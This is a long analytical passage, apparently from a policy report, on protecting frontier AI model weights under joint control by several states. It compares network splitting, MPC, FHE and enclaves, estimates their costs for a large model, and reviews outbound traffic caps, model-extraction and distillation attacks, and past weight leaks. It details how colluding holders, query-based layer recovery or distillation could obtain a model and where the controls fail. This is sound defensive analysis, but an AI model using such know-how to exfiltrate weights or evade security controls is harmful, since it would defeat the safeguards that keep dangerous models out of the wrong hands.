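| Copies of each part (R) | Parts (S) | 3pR | Chance of a matching set in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.09 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.18 | 1 in 27 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.18 | 1 in 750 million |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | About 78% |

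The formula is an approximation that somewhat overstates the chance. With six copies and ten parts, the exact expression gives 1 in 62. With ten copies and ten parts, the approximation gives a number above 1, so the table shows the exact result.

With ten parts and three copies of each, an attacker who drew new places at every change would have all the parts within about two hours if there were no rotations. The rotations help a great deal, but how much depends heavily on the settings. Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2, and say that the attacker's chance of success then stays small even for a very large T. With only ten parts, it doesn't stay small enough for a model worth stealing, and the change that helps most is splitting the model into more parts.

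### Holders who pool their parts

All of this assumes a small attacker among many participants, most of them honest. Long and colleagues write that security weakens if a large share is dishonest. Joint control among nine states is different because the states have fixed parts and nobody rejoins under a false name. If all nine want a copy, they can agree on a moment, save their parts and put them together. The parts must match at any given moment for the model to run, so even rotating them every second wouldn't prevent this.

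If eight of the nine parties collude, their parts fit together and they only have to retrain the ninth. Splitting the network among nine parties therefore gives a 9-of-9 threshold for running the model, so any party can veto its use, but only a rather weak 8-of-9 threshold against theft. A smaller group can steal it too, but presumably needs more retraining for each missing part.

Lowering the threshold for running the model makes this worse. Under a 6-of-9 rule, any six states must have every part between them, while any five must lack at least one. As in the padlock puzzle from Shamir's paper, this takes one part for each possible group of four states, held only by those four. There are 126 such groups, and each state would hold 56 of the parts. Any five states would then have 125 of the 126 parts and lack less than 1% of the model. If a skip connection ran past the gap, the model might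 work tolerably without any retraining. If a key were split into Shamir shares instead, any five shares would reveal nothing about it.

Storing each part with four parties also makes theft by outsiders easier, since a thief can take it from whichever holder has the worst security.

### Keeping a small part under joint control

A group could also leave most of the network with one operator and keep only a small, essential piece under joint control. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach, meant to let anyone download and run a model while its owner still authorises each use. The user sends the owner a fingerprint of the prompt, and the owner returns a signed permission that works only for that prompt. Anyone with the program could delete a simple signature check, so the paper proposes, among other designs, putting a "minimal control core" in an enclave or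 a small cryptographic computation and disguising the rest of the model with software techniques. The overhead grows with the size of the core.

In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, one owner holds the permission key. Nine keyholders could instead share the key and sign each permission jointly, or they could run the core itself with MPC. PUMA's 200 seconds for a whole model would fall if the protocol covered only one layer in a hundred. Cheng and colleagues don't propose joint control, and they rate the hybrid design as only partly robust against someone who can inspect the whole program.

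The core has to be hard to replace, and small parts of a network often aren't. In the 2018 experiments, A3C's first layer was tiny but hard to recover, whereas an attacker without ResNet50's first layer could regain 90% of the model's progress with 2% of the training compute. The core's position also matters. The last layer would be a bad choice, because *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered that layer from commercial language models just by sending queries through the public interface. OpenAI had approved the attack on its models.

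Worse, the operator sees what goes into the core and what comes out, since its own layers are on both sides. If the core is a single layer, that can be enough to solve for the weights directly. For example, a layer might multiply its input by the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (1, −3), then replace negative numbers with zero. An operator who sends in (1, 0) gets back (3, 1), which is the first column. Sending in (0, −1) gives (1, 3), which is the second column with its signs flipped, so two queries reveal the whole layer. A core made of many layers is much harder to solve, but every token still gives the operator another example to train a substitute on.

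Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for whole models. An attacker can learn a model to within an error ε from a number of authorised answers that grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε². To prevent this, owners have to cap the number of answers, and no scheme is perfectly secure if answers are unlimited. By the same reasoning, a smaller core is easier to protect but can be imitated from fewer examples. For a core to last, a group would probably have to make it large, limit queries, or hide its inputs and outputs by also putting the neighbouring layers under MPC or in an enclave.

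### Whom a 40 to 60% cost deters

RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. At 40 to 60% of that, a thief with most of the parts would have to spend another $31 million to $47 million and find a computing cluster to use. That is close to complete protection against a criminal group or a disgruntled employee. Long and colleagues consider even 10% of the training cost out of reach for individual attackers, alone or in coalitions, and that seems right for volunteers on the internet.

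Splitting the network is weak protection against a state or an AI laboratory with its own cluster. Repairing the model at forty per cent of the compute of a three-month training run would take about five weeks. Such a party could probably afford to train a model from scratch, so stolen parts would save it around half the cost. They would also give it the benefit of the original developer's skill, which may be worth more than the savings. A government with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers might be unable to build a comparable model at any price but still be able to repair one.

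The attacker in these measurements also has the full training data. A state that has the chips but not the data would have to use other text and would probably spend more. But a keyholder in a working arrangement can query the complete model every day and train its substitute on the answers, which the 2018 experiments didn't account for.

So splitting the network doesn't by itself suit the nine founding states, because several could pay for the retraining and any of them might have a motive. It makes more sense as a second barrier, with each state running its part inside enclaves. A state that broke into its own chips would then get one ninth of the network instead of all of it, and would still have to recruit the others or pay for the retraining. Splitting would add little to the enclaves' own overhead, apart from the delay of sending each token around nine countries.

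## Estimating the cost for a frontier model

The models in the MPC and FHE tests are small, with at most about 16 billion weights. To know what a frontier model would cost, a designer has to extrapolate, and this is easiest with a model whose size is public. Mistral Large 4 will do, although joint control would be pointless for it, because anyone can download its weights. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. (Gerke, in *Large 4*, a preview for the German site Hardwareluxx, had reported about 49 billion. For estimates this rough, the difference doesn't matter.)

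At one byte per weight, the plaintext model takes up 1.05 terabytes and fits in the memory of six B200 GPUs. Under the three-party sharing that PUMA uses, each party holds two 64-bit shares of every weight, or 16 bytes. Each party's shares take up 16.8 terabytes and fill 92 B200s, so the three parties need 276. That is many GPUs, but far fewer than the 3,800 on which Gerke reports that Mistral trained the model. Encrypting the weights under FHE would take far more space, about 460 terabytes if we scale up the earlier estimate for Llama-3-8B.

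### Three terms

The time per token under MPC is roughly

$$T = C + \frac{V}{B} + R \times d$$

Here C is the time each party spends computing on its own, V is the traffic, B the bandwidth, R the number of communication rounds and d the network delay. A round is a set of messages that the parties must receive before they can take the next step. The formula overstates the time a little, because a machine can often compute while messages are in transit.

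For the matrix products alone, C could be very small. Each party has to read its shares of the 52 billion active weights, which total 832 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, according to figures in You and colleagues, so reading the shares at one card's speed would take a quarter of a second. The multiplications would take less than a tenth of that. The shares are too large for one card, and splitting them across many cards that read in parallel would shorten the time further.

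Measured systems are far above this lower bound. FuseFSS took 5.6 seconds for a 16-token pass through LLaMA-7B, with weights that both servers could read. Scaling that time by the number of active weights gives 42 seconds for Large 4, and scaling PUMA's CPU times gives about 20 minutes. For a GPU system, 1 to 42 seconds seems a reasonable range, though the low end assumes much better engineering than FuseFSS's.

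Traffic grows much more slowly than the number of weights, because in a matrix product each party sends only one number per output. Doubling both dimensions of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns quadruples its weights, from 17 million to 67 million, but only doubles the traffic, from 33 to 66 kilobytes per token. Rounding and nonlinear functions cause most of the remaining traffic, and they too work on the layers' outputs. (With two servers and a dealer, the servers can mask each weight matrix once, reveal the difference, and reuse it for every query. For Large 4 that one-time exchange would be 8.4 terabytes from each server.)

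PUMA moved 1.8 gigabytes for eight tokens of LLaMA-7B, or about 0.23 gigabytes per token. If Large 4 has 60 layers, compared with 32 in LLaMA-7B, and each is twice as wide, the traffic would be 0.84 gigabytes per token. That is less than four times LLaMA-7B's traffic, for a model with 150 times as many weights. The layer count and width for Large 4 are guesses.

The third term is the number of communication rounds. The network projections by Ma and colleagues imply about 1,100 rounds for the 12 layers of BERT-base, or about 90 per layer. At that rate, a 60-layer model needs about 5,500. Adding GPUs doesn't reduce this number, because the layers run one after another.

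### Distance between the parties

The table shows what the last two terms come to for one token of Large 4, with 1,000 rounds as an optimistic case.

| Where the servers are | Delay | Bandwidth | Sending 0.84 GB | Waiting, 1,000 rounds | Waiting, 5,500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 0.1 ms | 100 Gbit/s | 0.07 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| A few hundred kilometres apart | 4 ms | 3.2 Gbit/s | 2.1 s | 4 s | 22 s |
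| Opposite ends of the US | 35 ms | 5 Gbit/s | 1.3 s | 35 s | 3.2 min |
| Different continents | 80 ms | 1 Gbit/s | 6.7 s | 80 s | 7.3 min |

The second row uses the wide-area network that Ma and colleagues assume. The third uses the test network from *LRD-MPC* (2026), whose 35-millisecond delay represents the average between northern and southern US cities.

With a delay of 80 milliseconds per round, 1,000 sequential rounds take 80 seconds per token, whatever hardware the parties own. Engineers can't do much to shorten the delay, because light needs about 80 milliseconds to travel 16,000 kilometres through optical fibre, roughly the distance from Washington to Canberra. A million output tokens, which Mistral sells for $2.10, would take two and a half years to produce one after another.

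This is a problem for joint control, which is safest when the servers are under different governments. Choosing jurisdictions that are close together would partly solve it. Servers in London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt would be under three of MacAskill's nine founding governments, and delays of perhaps 4 milliseconds would add up to about 22 seconds of waiting per token. The US would presumably object to having no server on its own soil, though the other founders might like it.

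Distance matters much less for the other methods, which need far fewer exchanges per token.

### Which experts are active

Large 4 uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each token to a few. An ordinary server skips the rest. MPC and FHE hide the router's scores, and therefore which experts to skip. The parties can reveal the choice, hide it with some overhead, or run every expert and hide which results are used.

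Revealing the choice of experts adds the least overhead, but it leaks information about the prompt. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that in the tenth layer of DeepSeekMoE, an open model, maths problems often activated experts 3 and 60, while reading and reasoning questions activated all the experts evenly. Someone who sees the routing can therefore guess what kind of question a user asked. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for running a 15-billion-weight model of DNA sequences under homomorphic encryption, allows part of this leak. Its servers can see which layer and expert each job belongs to, and how many tokens the job contains unless the user pads it with dummy tokens.

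Running every expert leaks nothing, but for Large 4 it uses 20 times as many weights. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running every expert increases expert computation about 15 times for a Qwen model that activates 4 of its 60 experts.

Their own method gives every expert the same fixed number of tokens. Experts with too few get dummy tokens, and experts with too many drop those with the lowest router confidence. Dropping tokens at random lowered accuracy by up to 7%. When tokens were dropped by router confidence instead, the models kept 99.2% of their original accuracy on average over eight sets of questions. On models of up to 16.4 billion weights, the method was 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than running every expert and about as fast as revealing which experts the router chose.

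Fixed quotas need many tokens at once, however. A prompt supplies them, but a model writing an answer for one user processes one token at a time, so every expert still runs, on either that token or a dummy. An operator could fill the quotas by combining many users' requests, but then whose tokens get dropped would depend on who else was using the model at that moment.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, hide the choice by merging the experts first. Suppose two experts each consist of one weight, 5 and 2, and the router has picked the second. The hidden selection bits are 0 and 1, and 0×5 + 1×2 = 2 gives the chosen weight without showing which expert it came from. The system then multiplies only that weight by the input. With eight input tokens and a 7-billion-weight model that has 128 experts per layer, this took 12.1 minutes on a local network, against 32.3 minutes for an earlier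 system, BumbleBee, that ran every expert. On a slower network with a 4-millisecond delay, the times were 14.7 and 34.9 minutes. Traffic fell from 19.1 gigabytes to 2.9. They didn't test more than 128 experts because the machines, with 128 gigabytes of memory each, ran out of it. (One column of their results, for 32 experts on the slower network, repeats the figures of a smaller model exactly and must be a copying error.)

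In both systems a server holds the weights in plaintext, so neither provides joint control. Shen and colleagues' method depends on this, because a server that knows all the experts' weights can merge them without sending anything. If the weights are in shares, the merged expert is a new set of hidden numbers, and the parties have to re-share every one. For 52 billion weights, that is about 416 gigabytes per party per token. *SecureRouter* picks a whole model from a secret-shared pool and retrieves its weights by oblivious transfer (a way to fetch one of several items without revealing which), so it presumably has the same problem.

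Running every expert would need at most 20 times the normal traffic, or 17 gigabytes. It adds few rounds of communication because the experts can run in parallel. At 10 gigabits per second, it would add about 14 seconds of sending plus the extra computing, a small increase for keyholders on different continents, who already wait minutes for each token.

Keyholders who mainly want to protect the weights should probably reveal which expert handles each token. This exposes little about the expert's weights, although someone who logs enough choices could train a copy of the router. It also makes users' topics partly visible to every party.

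### Batches, long prompts and agents

A forward pass needs about the same number of communication rounds for one token as for a thousand, so servers on different continents could process many users' requests during the same 440 seconds of waiting. Each user would still wait at least that long for each token. At 10 gigabits per second, sending the data for a batch of about 650 requests takes another 440 seconds, and total output across all users can't exceed 1.5 tokens per second at any batch size.

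Speculative decoding, which is common in ordinary inference, should also help here. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If four drafted tokens in a row are right, the parties get about five tokens for the wait of a single pass. The small model could run in plaintext if leaking its weights would be acceptable.

Long prompts are a bigger problem than long answers, because under MPC every comparison in the attention step produces a hidden score that needs further computation. In tests by Ma and colleagues on BERT-base, increasing the input from 32 to 512 tokens multiplied the time by 10 and the traffic by 35, from 0.18 to 6.3 gigabytes.

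Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. This estimate assumes that the model has 60 layers, that each layer makes 64 sets of comparisons in parallel, that each set compares every token with all earlier ones, and that each comparison sends only one 64-bit number between the parties. A full-length prompt would then generate 15 petabytes of traffic, which would take more than four months to send at 10 gigabits per second. Each further token of the answer would add 31 gigabytes. Models that skip some comparisons would need less traffic, but a jointly controlled model under MPC would clearly have to work with short prompts.

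That rules out most agents, which work through a task on their own by writing, running tools and reading the results. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second for three hours produces 540,000 tokens. At 80 seconds per token, that would take 500 days. In a single data centre, at 1 to 43 seconds per token, it would take between six days and nine months. A dealer would also have to supply one-time keys fast enough. FuseFSS needed about 1.35 gigabytes of these keys for each additional token in a LLaMA-7B pass, so 540,000 tokens would use about 730 terabytes, for a model with less than 1% of Large 4's weights.

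### The same model under FHE

Cachemir estimates 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B. If the time grows in proportion to the number of active weights, Large 4 would take about 10 minutes per token. If encrypting the weights also makes the whole computation 30 times slower, as crudely estimated for matrix products, a token would take more than five hours on one GPU. Using several GPUs would shorten this, though not in proportion to their number.

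Both figures assume that the operator knows which experts to run. It can't read the router's encrypted scores, so the keyholders would have to decrypt the choice of experts at each layer. With 60 layers and a 160-millisecond round trip between continents, that adds about 10 seconds per token, which is negligible compared with the computing time. If the keyholders won't reveal the choice, the operator has to run all the experts, and the time per token rises from five hours to more than four days.

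### What faster chips and better protocols could change

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues called enclaves the only practical way to protect language model inference. They put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times and thought this made it infeasible for language models. Their view of feasibility now looks too pessimistic, since several groups have run Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, but their overhead estimate is still about right.

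Chip designers have built both custom and reprogrammable accelerators for FHE's basic operations. You et al. preferred ordinary GPUs because they require no special manufacturing, but their measurements give some idea of what a specialized chip would need. An RTX PRO 6000 does six times as many integer operations per second as an A100 but reads its memory about a fifth more slowly, and it processed a Llama-3-8B prompt only 1.8 times faster. Increasing a chip's arithmetic speed alone would therefore bring a limited speedup, because FHE also has to move a lot of data. The links between chips matter too. Bootstrapping on eight RTX 4090s, which have slow connections, took 33.5 milliseconds, the same as on one.

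Faster chips would help FHE much more than MPC between continents. Computing 100 times faster would cut FHE's five hours per token to about three minutes, but it would only cut MPC's 8.2 minutes to 7.4, because nearly all of that time is spent waiting for messages between the parties.

MPC needs protocols with fewer rounds instead. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) favours mixing methods, as the earlier system Chameleon did. The parties compute the matrix products on shares and use garbled circuits for the nonlinear functions. In a garbled circuit, one party sends a scrambled version of the entire function, and the other evaluates it without further communication. This keeps the number of rounds small however complicated the function is, but increases traffic. *From Models to Services* also mentions protocols for softmax and GeLU with a fixed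 number of rounds.

If such methods cut the rounds from about 90 per layer to 10, network delay would add 48 seconds per token for Large 4 on a network with 80-millisecond latency. One round per layer, which is probably unattainable, would still add 4.8 seconds per token.

*LRD-MPC* reduces computation by replacing a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million weights, while two matrices of 8,192 by 1,024 have 17 million between them. The resulting model only approximates the original. The second product can also add a round of communication, so the method suits servers that are close together better than distant ones.

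### Four methods side by side

All the figures in the third column are extrapolated. They assume that the model has 60 layers, that the choice of experts is revealed, and that the parties follow the protocol. The figures in the other columns come from published tests or, where marked, from estimates based on those tests.

| Method | Overhead in tests | Large 4, per token (extrapolated) | Largest model run | Who must be online | What the keyholders trust |
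|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves | 1–14% on patched B200s | 2–14% longer than normal | Qwen3.5-397B | Six keyholders at each start or renewal | The chip maker, the approved program and whoever can touch the machines |
| MPC | Over 160 s per token (LLaMA-7B on CPUs) | 1–43 s in one data centre, 1.5–8 min between continents | LLaMA-7B with weights hidden from everyone, 16.4 billion weights with a provider who knows them | Every computing party, for every token | That no two parties collude (in PUMA) |
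| FHE | About 12,000 times (estimated, readable weights) | 10 min with readable weights, 5 h with encrypted ones, on one GPU | Llama-3-8B, readable weights | Six keyholders, for every token | That no six keyholders collude, and that someone checks what they decrypt |
| Splitting | 3% for changing the weights, plus network delay | About 0.5 s across nine countries | 70 billion weights, or 1 billion with changing weights | A holder of every part, for every token | That retraining the missing parts costs too much |

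The enclave estimate is the most reliable because, at one byte per weight, Large 4 fits on one machine with eight B200s (1.46 terabytes of memory in total), the setup used for most of the recent measurements. The MPC and FHE estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten.

A slowdown of several thousand times is tolerable when the questions are few, short and known in advance, as in testing a model. Suppose evaluators have 500 multiple-choice questions of 200 tokens each and need a one-token answer to each. The servers can process all the questions in one pass, so they wait for the communication rounds only once. With a 10-gigabit link and one fast GPU per party, the traffic would take about 19 hours and the computing perhaps 14, which is acceptable for an evaluation run a few times a year.

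The wait could also be worthwhile for rare, important questions, such as asking a shelved model to check a vaccine design. With the parties on different continents, a 100-token answer would take between two and a half and fourteen hours, compared with about three weeks under FHE with encrypted weights. Services that earn money by the token, such as chat and coding assistants, need enclaves or splitting and have to accept their weaker guarantees.

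## Why one decryption or leak ends the protection

Suppose six of the nine founding states approve a decryption, and an engineer at the site copies the plaintext weights onto a drive. The engineer can now run the model without a key, so the six states can't stop the engineer by withdrawing their consent. Generating a new key protects only the copies the states still have, and refreshing the shares hinders only people who still need to decrypt the weights.

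The states that voted against the decryption lose the most. Before the vote, the three opponents needed one more state to block it, whereas after the leak all nine states together can't stop the engineer. The three can still vote on the next model, but they can never again help block the use of this one.

A group that wrongly refuses a decryption can change its mind a week later. A leak is permanent, so small risks add up over the life of the scheme. If each release of plaintext weights to an ordinary machine has a 1% chance of ending in a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 releases is 63%. Daily sessions inside an enclave may be far safer, but even at 1 chance in 10,000 per session, the risk over ten years is about 31%. (Both percentages per occasion are illustrative.)

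A thief who has the decryption key and the encrypted file can decrypt it privately, so revoking the key doesn't stop them. Revocation works for signing keys because other people have to accept a signature, and they can stop doing so once the owner revokes the key.

Computing time doesn't have this problem either, since its users need more of it every day. A provider that has rented out a thousand chips for a week can decline to renew. With MPC, FHE or token budgets inside an enclave, keyholders can likewise approve use of a model in small amounts and then stop. But if they let someone take the weights away, they can't undo that decision, even if the contract requires the weights to be returned.

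### Losing the key and losing the file

A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so someone can photograph it or read it out over the phone in a minute or two. A terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit link and 93 days over a one-megabit link, and someone watching the network has a fair chance of noticing. A thief without the plaintext weights needs both the key and the encrypted file.

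| | Encrypted file is only at guarded sites | Thief has a copy of the encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| Key is safe | Nothing lost | Nothing lost yet, but the thief can wait |
| Key has leaked | The group can lock the file under a new key | The model is lost |

If the key leaks while the file is still at guarded sites, the group can recover by re-encrypting the file under a new key and destroying the old ciphertext. This no longer works if every keyholder has a copy of the file, because a thief who has broken into six governments to steal their key shares can probably take the file from one of them too. Giving each founder a copy prevents any one country from withholding the file, but three copies in three countries would do that nearly as well and leave six fewer places to guard.

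Encrypting each copy with its own weight key would also help. Threshold decryption gives an enclave one weight key, and if that key leaks, it opens only one of the three copies. (A leak of the joint private key would still open them all.)

A thief with the encrypted file can keep it for decades, waiting for the keyholders to make a mistake or for a computer that can break the encryption. A large enough quantum computer would break ElGamal, the method that wrapped the weight key in the earlier example, but not AES with a 256-bit key. Cryptographers have designed public-key methods to withstand such machines, and a group that wants a model to stay locked for ten years or more should use one of them.

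### Limiting outgoing traffic

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights file while it is still inside the data centre, even if nobody notices the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that over the network. That is 1% of a one-terabyte model.

The most detailed plan for such a cap comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI laboratories and is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They place every machine that handles the weights in a "Weight Enclave", meaning an isolated network inside a single facility, not a protected area of a chip. Hardware at the boundary limits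 how fast data can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues note that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The table shows the effect for a one-terabyte model, assuming about four bytes of text per token and a cap just large enough for the service.

| Output per day | Daily cap | Time to steal 1 TB using the whole cap | Using 1% of the cap |
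|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 4 MB | 680 years | 68,000 years |
| 1 billion tokens | 4 GB | 250 days | 68 years |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4 TB | 6 hours | 25 days |

A cap therefore protects a model with a few hundred users very well, but a very popular chatbot poorly. A thief can also halve the times by storing each weight in half as many bits, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

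Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that text is much easier to compress than weights, so compressing the text lets a defender tighten the cap without cutting off users. If text shrinks to a tenth of its size and the cap shrinks with it, stealing the billion-token model takes almost seven years instead of 250 days. The paper also sketches a design in which a weaker "gateway" model writes the text for users, and the strongest model only answers the gateway's questions, within a strict limit on bits. At ten bits per request, the figure in the title, a million requests a day would need 1.25 megabytes, and a terabyte would take over 2,000 years to leak.

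Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar ways to send out less data, such as removing the model's reasoning from an answer or sending only a plan for weaker models to carry out. Their network has no outside connections, so it suits a laboratory's internal use and not a public service. They also leave open whether laboratories could train a model across several sites under such a cap.

A cap this tight would also rule out MPC between countries. At the 0.84 gigabytes per token estimated for Mistral Large 4, five tokens would exceed the 4-gigabyte allowance. Designers who choose MPC therefore cannot use such a cap, even though two colluding parties can send each other their shares over the same links.

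*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting outgoing traffic in addition to checking what an inference server sends, and reports that Anthropic already uses such limits. It adds a rule that no message may leave the server unless it answers an incoming request. A hacked server then can't start sending weights on its own, so the thief needs an accomplice who poses as a user. If the operator also checks users' identities, it knows which user to investigate first when traffic looks odd.

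None of this stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or a host government from taking the machines. It also can't protect the key, because the key is small enough to fit in a single short answer.

### Two models that got out

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a member of the message board 4chan then posted a torrent of the model, the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak, and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

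At two bytes per weight, the largest version is 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about three hours. Files spread quickly by torrent because everyone who downloads one also uploads it to others. If the number of copies doubled every three hours, one copy would become a thousand in 30 hours. A one-terabyte model would take 22 hours per copy on the same connection, which would hardly stop it from spreading.

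Meta responded with copyright notices. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 connected repositories. GitHub answers legal letters, but people who share a torrent from their own computers don't have to. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "within days". They warned that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked what Meta had done to track the copies and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface instead of handing out the weights.

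On about 28 January 2024, someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" uploaded a Mistral model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked, compressed version of an old model. Mensch apparently didn't ask for its removal, but commented that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still up when VentureBeat published its article.

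The two leaks probably did their owners little harm. Meta published later Llama models itself, and Mensch was already promising better models. The leaks are weaker evidence about a model that somebody tries hard to steal, because both companies had given readable weights to outsiders and neither model was very dangerous. But a joint key wouldn't have prevented either leak. Once a group votes to give approved researchers the weights, as in the "one release" form of consent, it depends on every recipient to keep them safe.

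### Losing a model through its answers

A model can also leak without anyone decrypting or stealing the file, because its answers contain information about it.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's older models for under $20 in queries, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. That is alarmingly cheap, but the last layer is a small part of a large model. If a model of Large 4's size had Llama 3's vocabulary and passed lists of 8,192 numbers between layers, its last layer would hold about one in a thousand of its weights. Nobody has published a way to get the rest of such a model at a similar price.

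Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is the larger threat. It produces a different model with some of the same abilities, without recovering the original weights. Laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

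If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or 64 gigabytes of text. A service that sells a billion tokens a day sends that much in 16 days, so a traffic cap that prevents the weights from being copied out would not block these answers. At Mistral's price for Large 4, $2.10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $34,000. Even at twenty times that price, they would cost under 1% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, although the imitator would also have to pay for its own training.

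In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies write that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and have greatly shortened development times and lowered costs. Some of the detail is doubtful, because the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1.

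Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China has called the claims "unfounded accusations" and says distillation is common across the industry. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI has since accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too. Outsiders can't check the account records behind these accusations, and the accusers have a commercial interest. Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason for the chip export controls it supports. Large-scale distillation probably happened, since several organisations describe it in similar terms, but how much it contributed to the Chinese models is much less clear.

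The laboratories have started to limit distillation. On 12 October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests distillers are harvesting about 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic did this partly by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its false positives below 0.1%. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it can count only the harvesting it knows about. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying other people's conversations with a model remains hard to stop.

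A joint key does not prevent distillation, because a distiller only has to be a customer. The keyholders would need to approve a program that limits accounts and request volumes. They might also have to vote on whether to subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. If 0.1% of innocent requests were wrongly flagged, a service with a million requests a day would give worse answers to up to 1,000 of them every day.

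Slow methods offer some accidental protection. MPC between continents produces an estimated total of at most 1.5 tokens per second, so collecting 16 billion tokens would take over 300 years.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A thief still needs computers to run the model. Large 4 needs only one eight-GPU server, which a criminal group could buy or rent. That would be enough for fraud or for searching software for flaws, but serving a whole country or doing large-scale AI research takes thousands of servers. A cloud company could refuse to rent servers to a known thief, but it would have trouble recognising the stolen model because a customer can run it in an enclave that hides it from the company.

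The need for computers to run the weights least hinders the insiders that joint control is mainly meant to stop, because a chief executive or head of state who seizes the weights probably controls the data centre too.

A stolen model also loses its advantage as open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months. On that estimate, a thief who stole the best model in the world would have about four months before anyone could download a comparable one, though the theft would still be expensive for the owner.

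A stolen model keeps its abilities even after newer models surpass it. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it can still do so in five years unless defences improve. The four months may depend partly on distillation. If the laboratories' new safeguards against it work and open models fall further behind, a stolen model will keep its value for longer.

A lead of a few months may also be enough for a power grab. Coups usually succeed or fail within days, and someone who uses exclusive access to a very capable model to take over a government doesn't need it to still be the best model a year later. The argument is strongest if AI is improving quickly, because a four-month lead would then mean a larger gap in ability.

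Under MacAskill's proposed project, a stolen model would probably take longer to become outdated. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries would get its benefits only if they stopped such training too. If that worked, there would be no open model four months behind. MacAskill also wants the project to be able to slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. The Forethought note says that even pausing for a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". A thief could use those months to train the stolen model further.

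### What to prepare before a leak

Keyholders have to do most of what they can about a leak before it happens. The most important rule is never to decrypt the weights outside protected hardware. A group should require all nine votes for any exception, such as giving a member its own copy. Protected hardware isn't enough by itself, because it can be physically attacked and the software allowed to run on it can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually permitted operations. For example, one approved routine might load the weights into memory and another might save a snapshot of that memory for debugging. Reviewers should therefore check what the approved programs can do together.

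There should be few encrypted copies, and those not in use should be offline, where no one can take them over a network. Each site should check regularly that its copy is still there, although this won't show whether someone has secretly copied it.

The developer can also mark each copy before encrypting it by making tiny changes to chosen weights, with different changes in each copy. If the model turns up online, the group can use the marks to identify which site it came from and investigate that site first. This could also deter insiders. But a thief with two marked copies can compare them to find the marks, and retraining or heavily rounding the weights may remove them.

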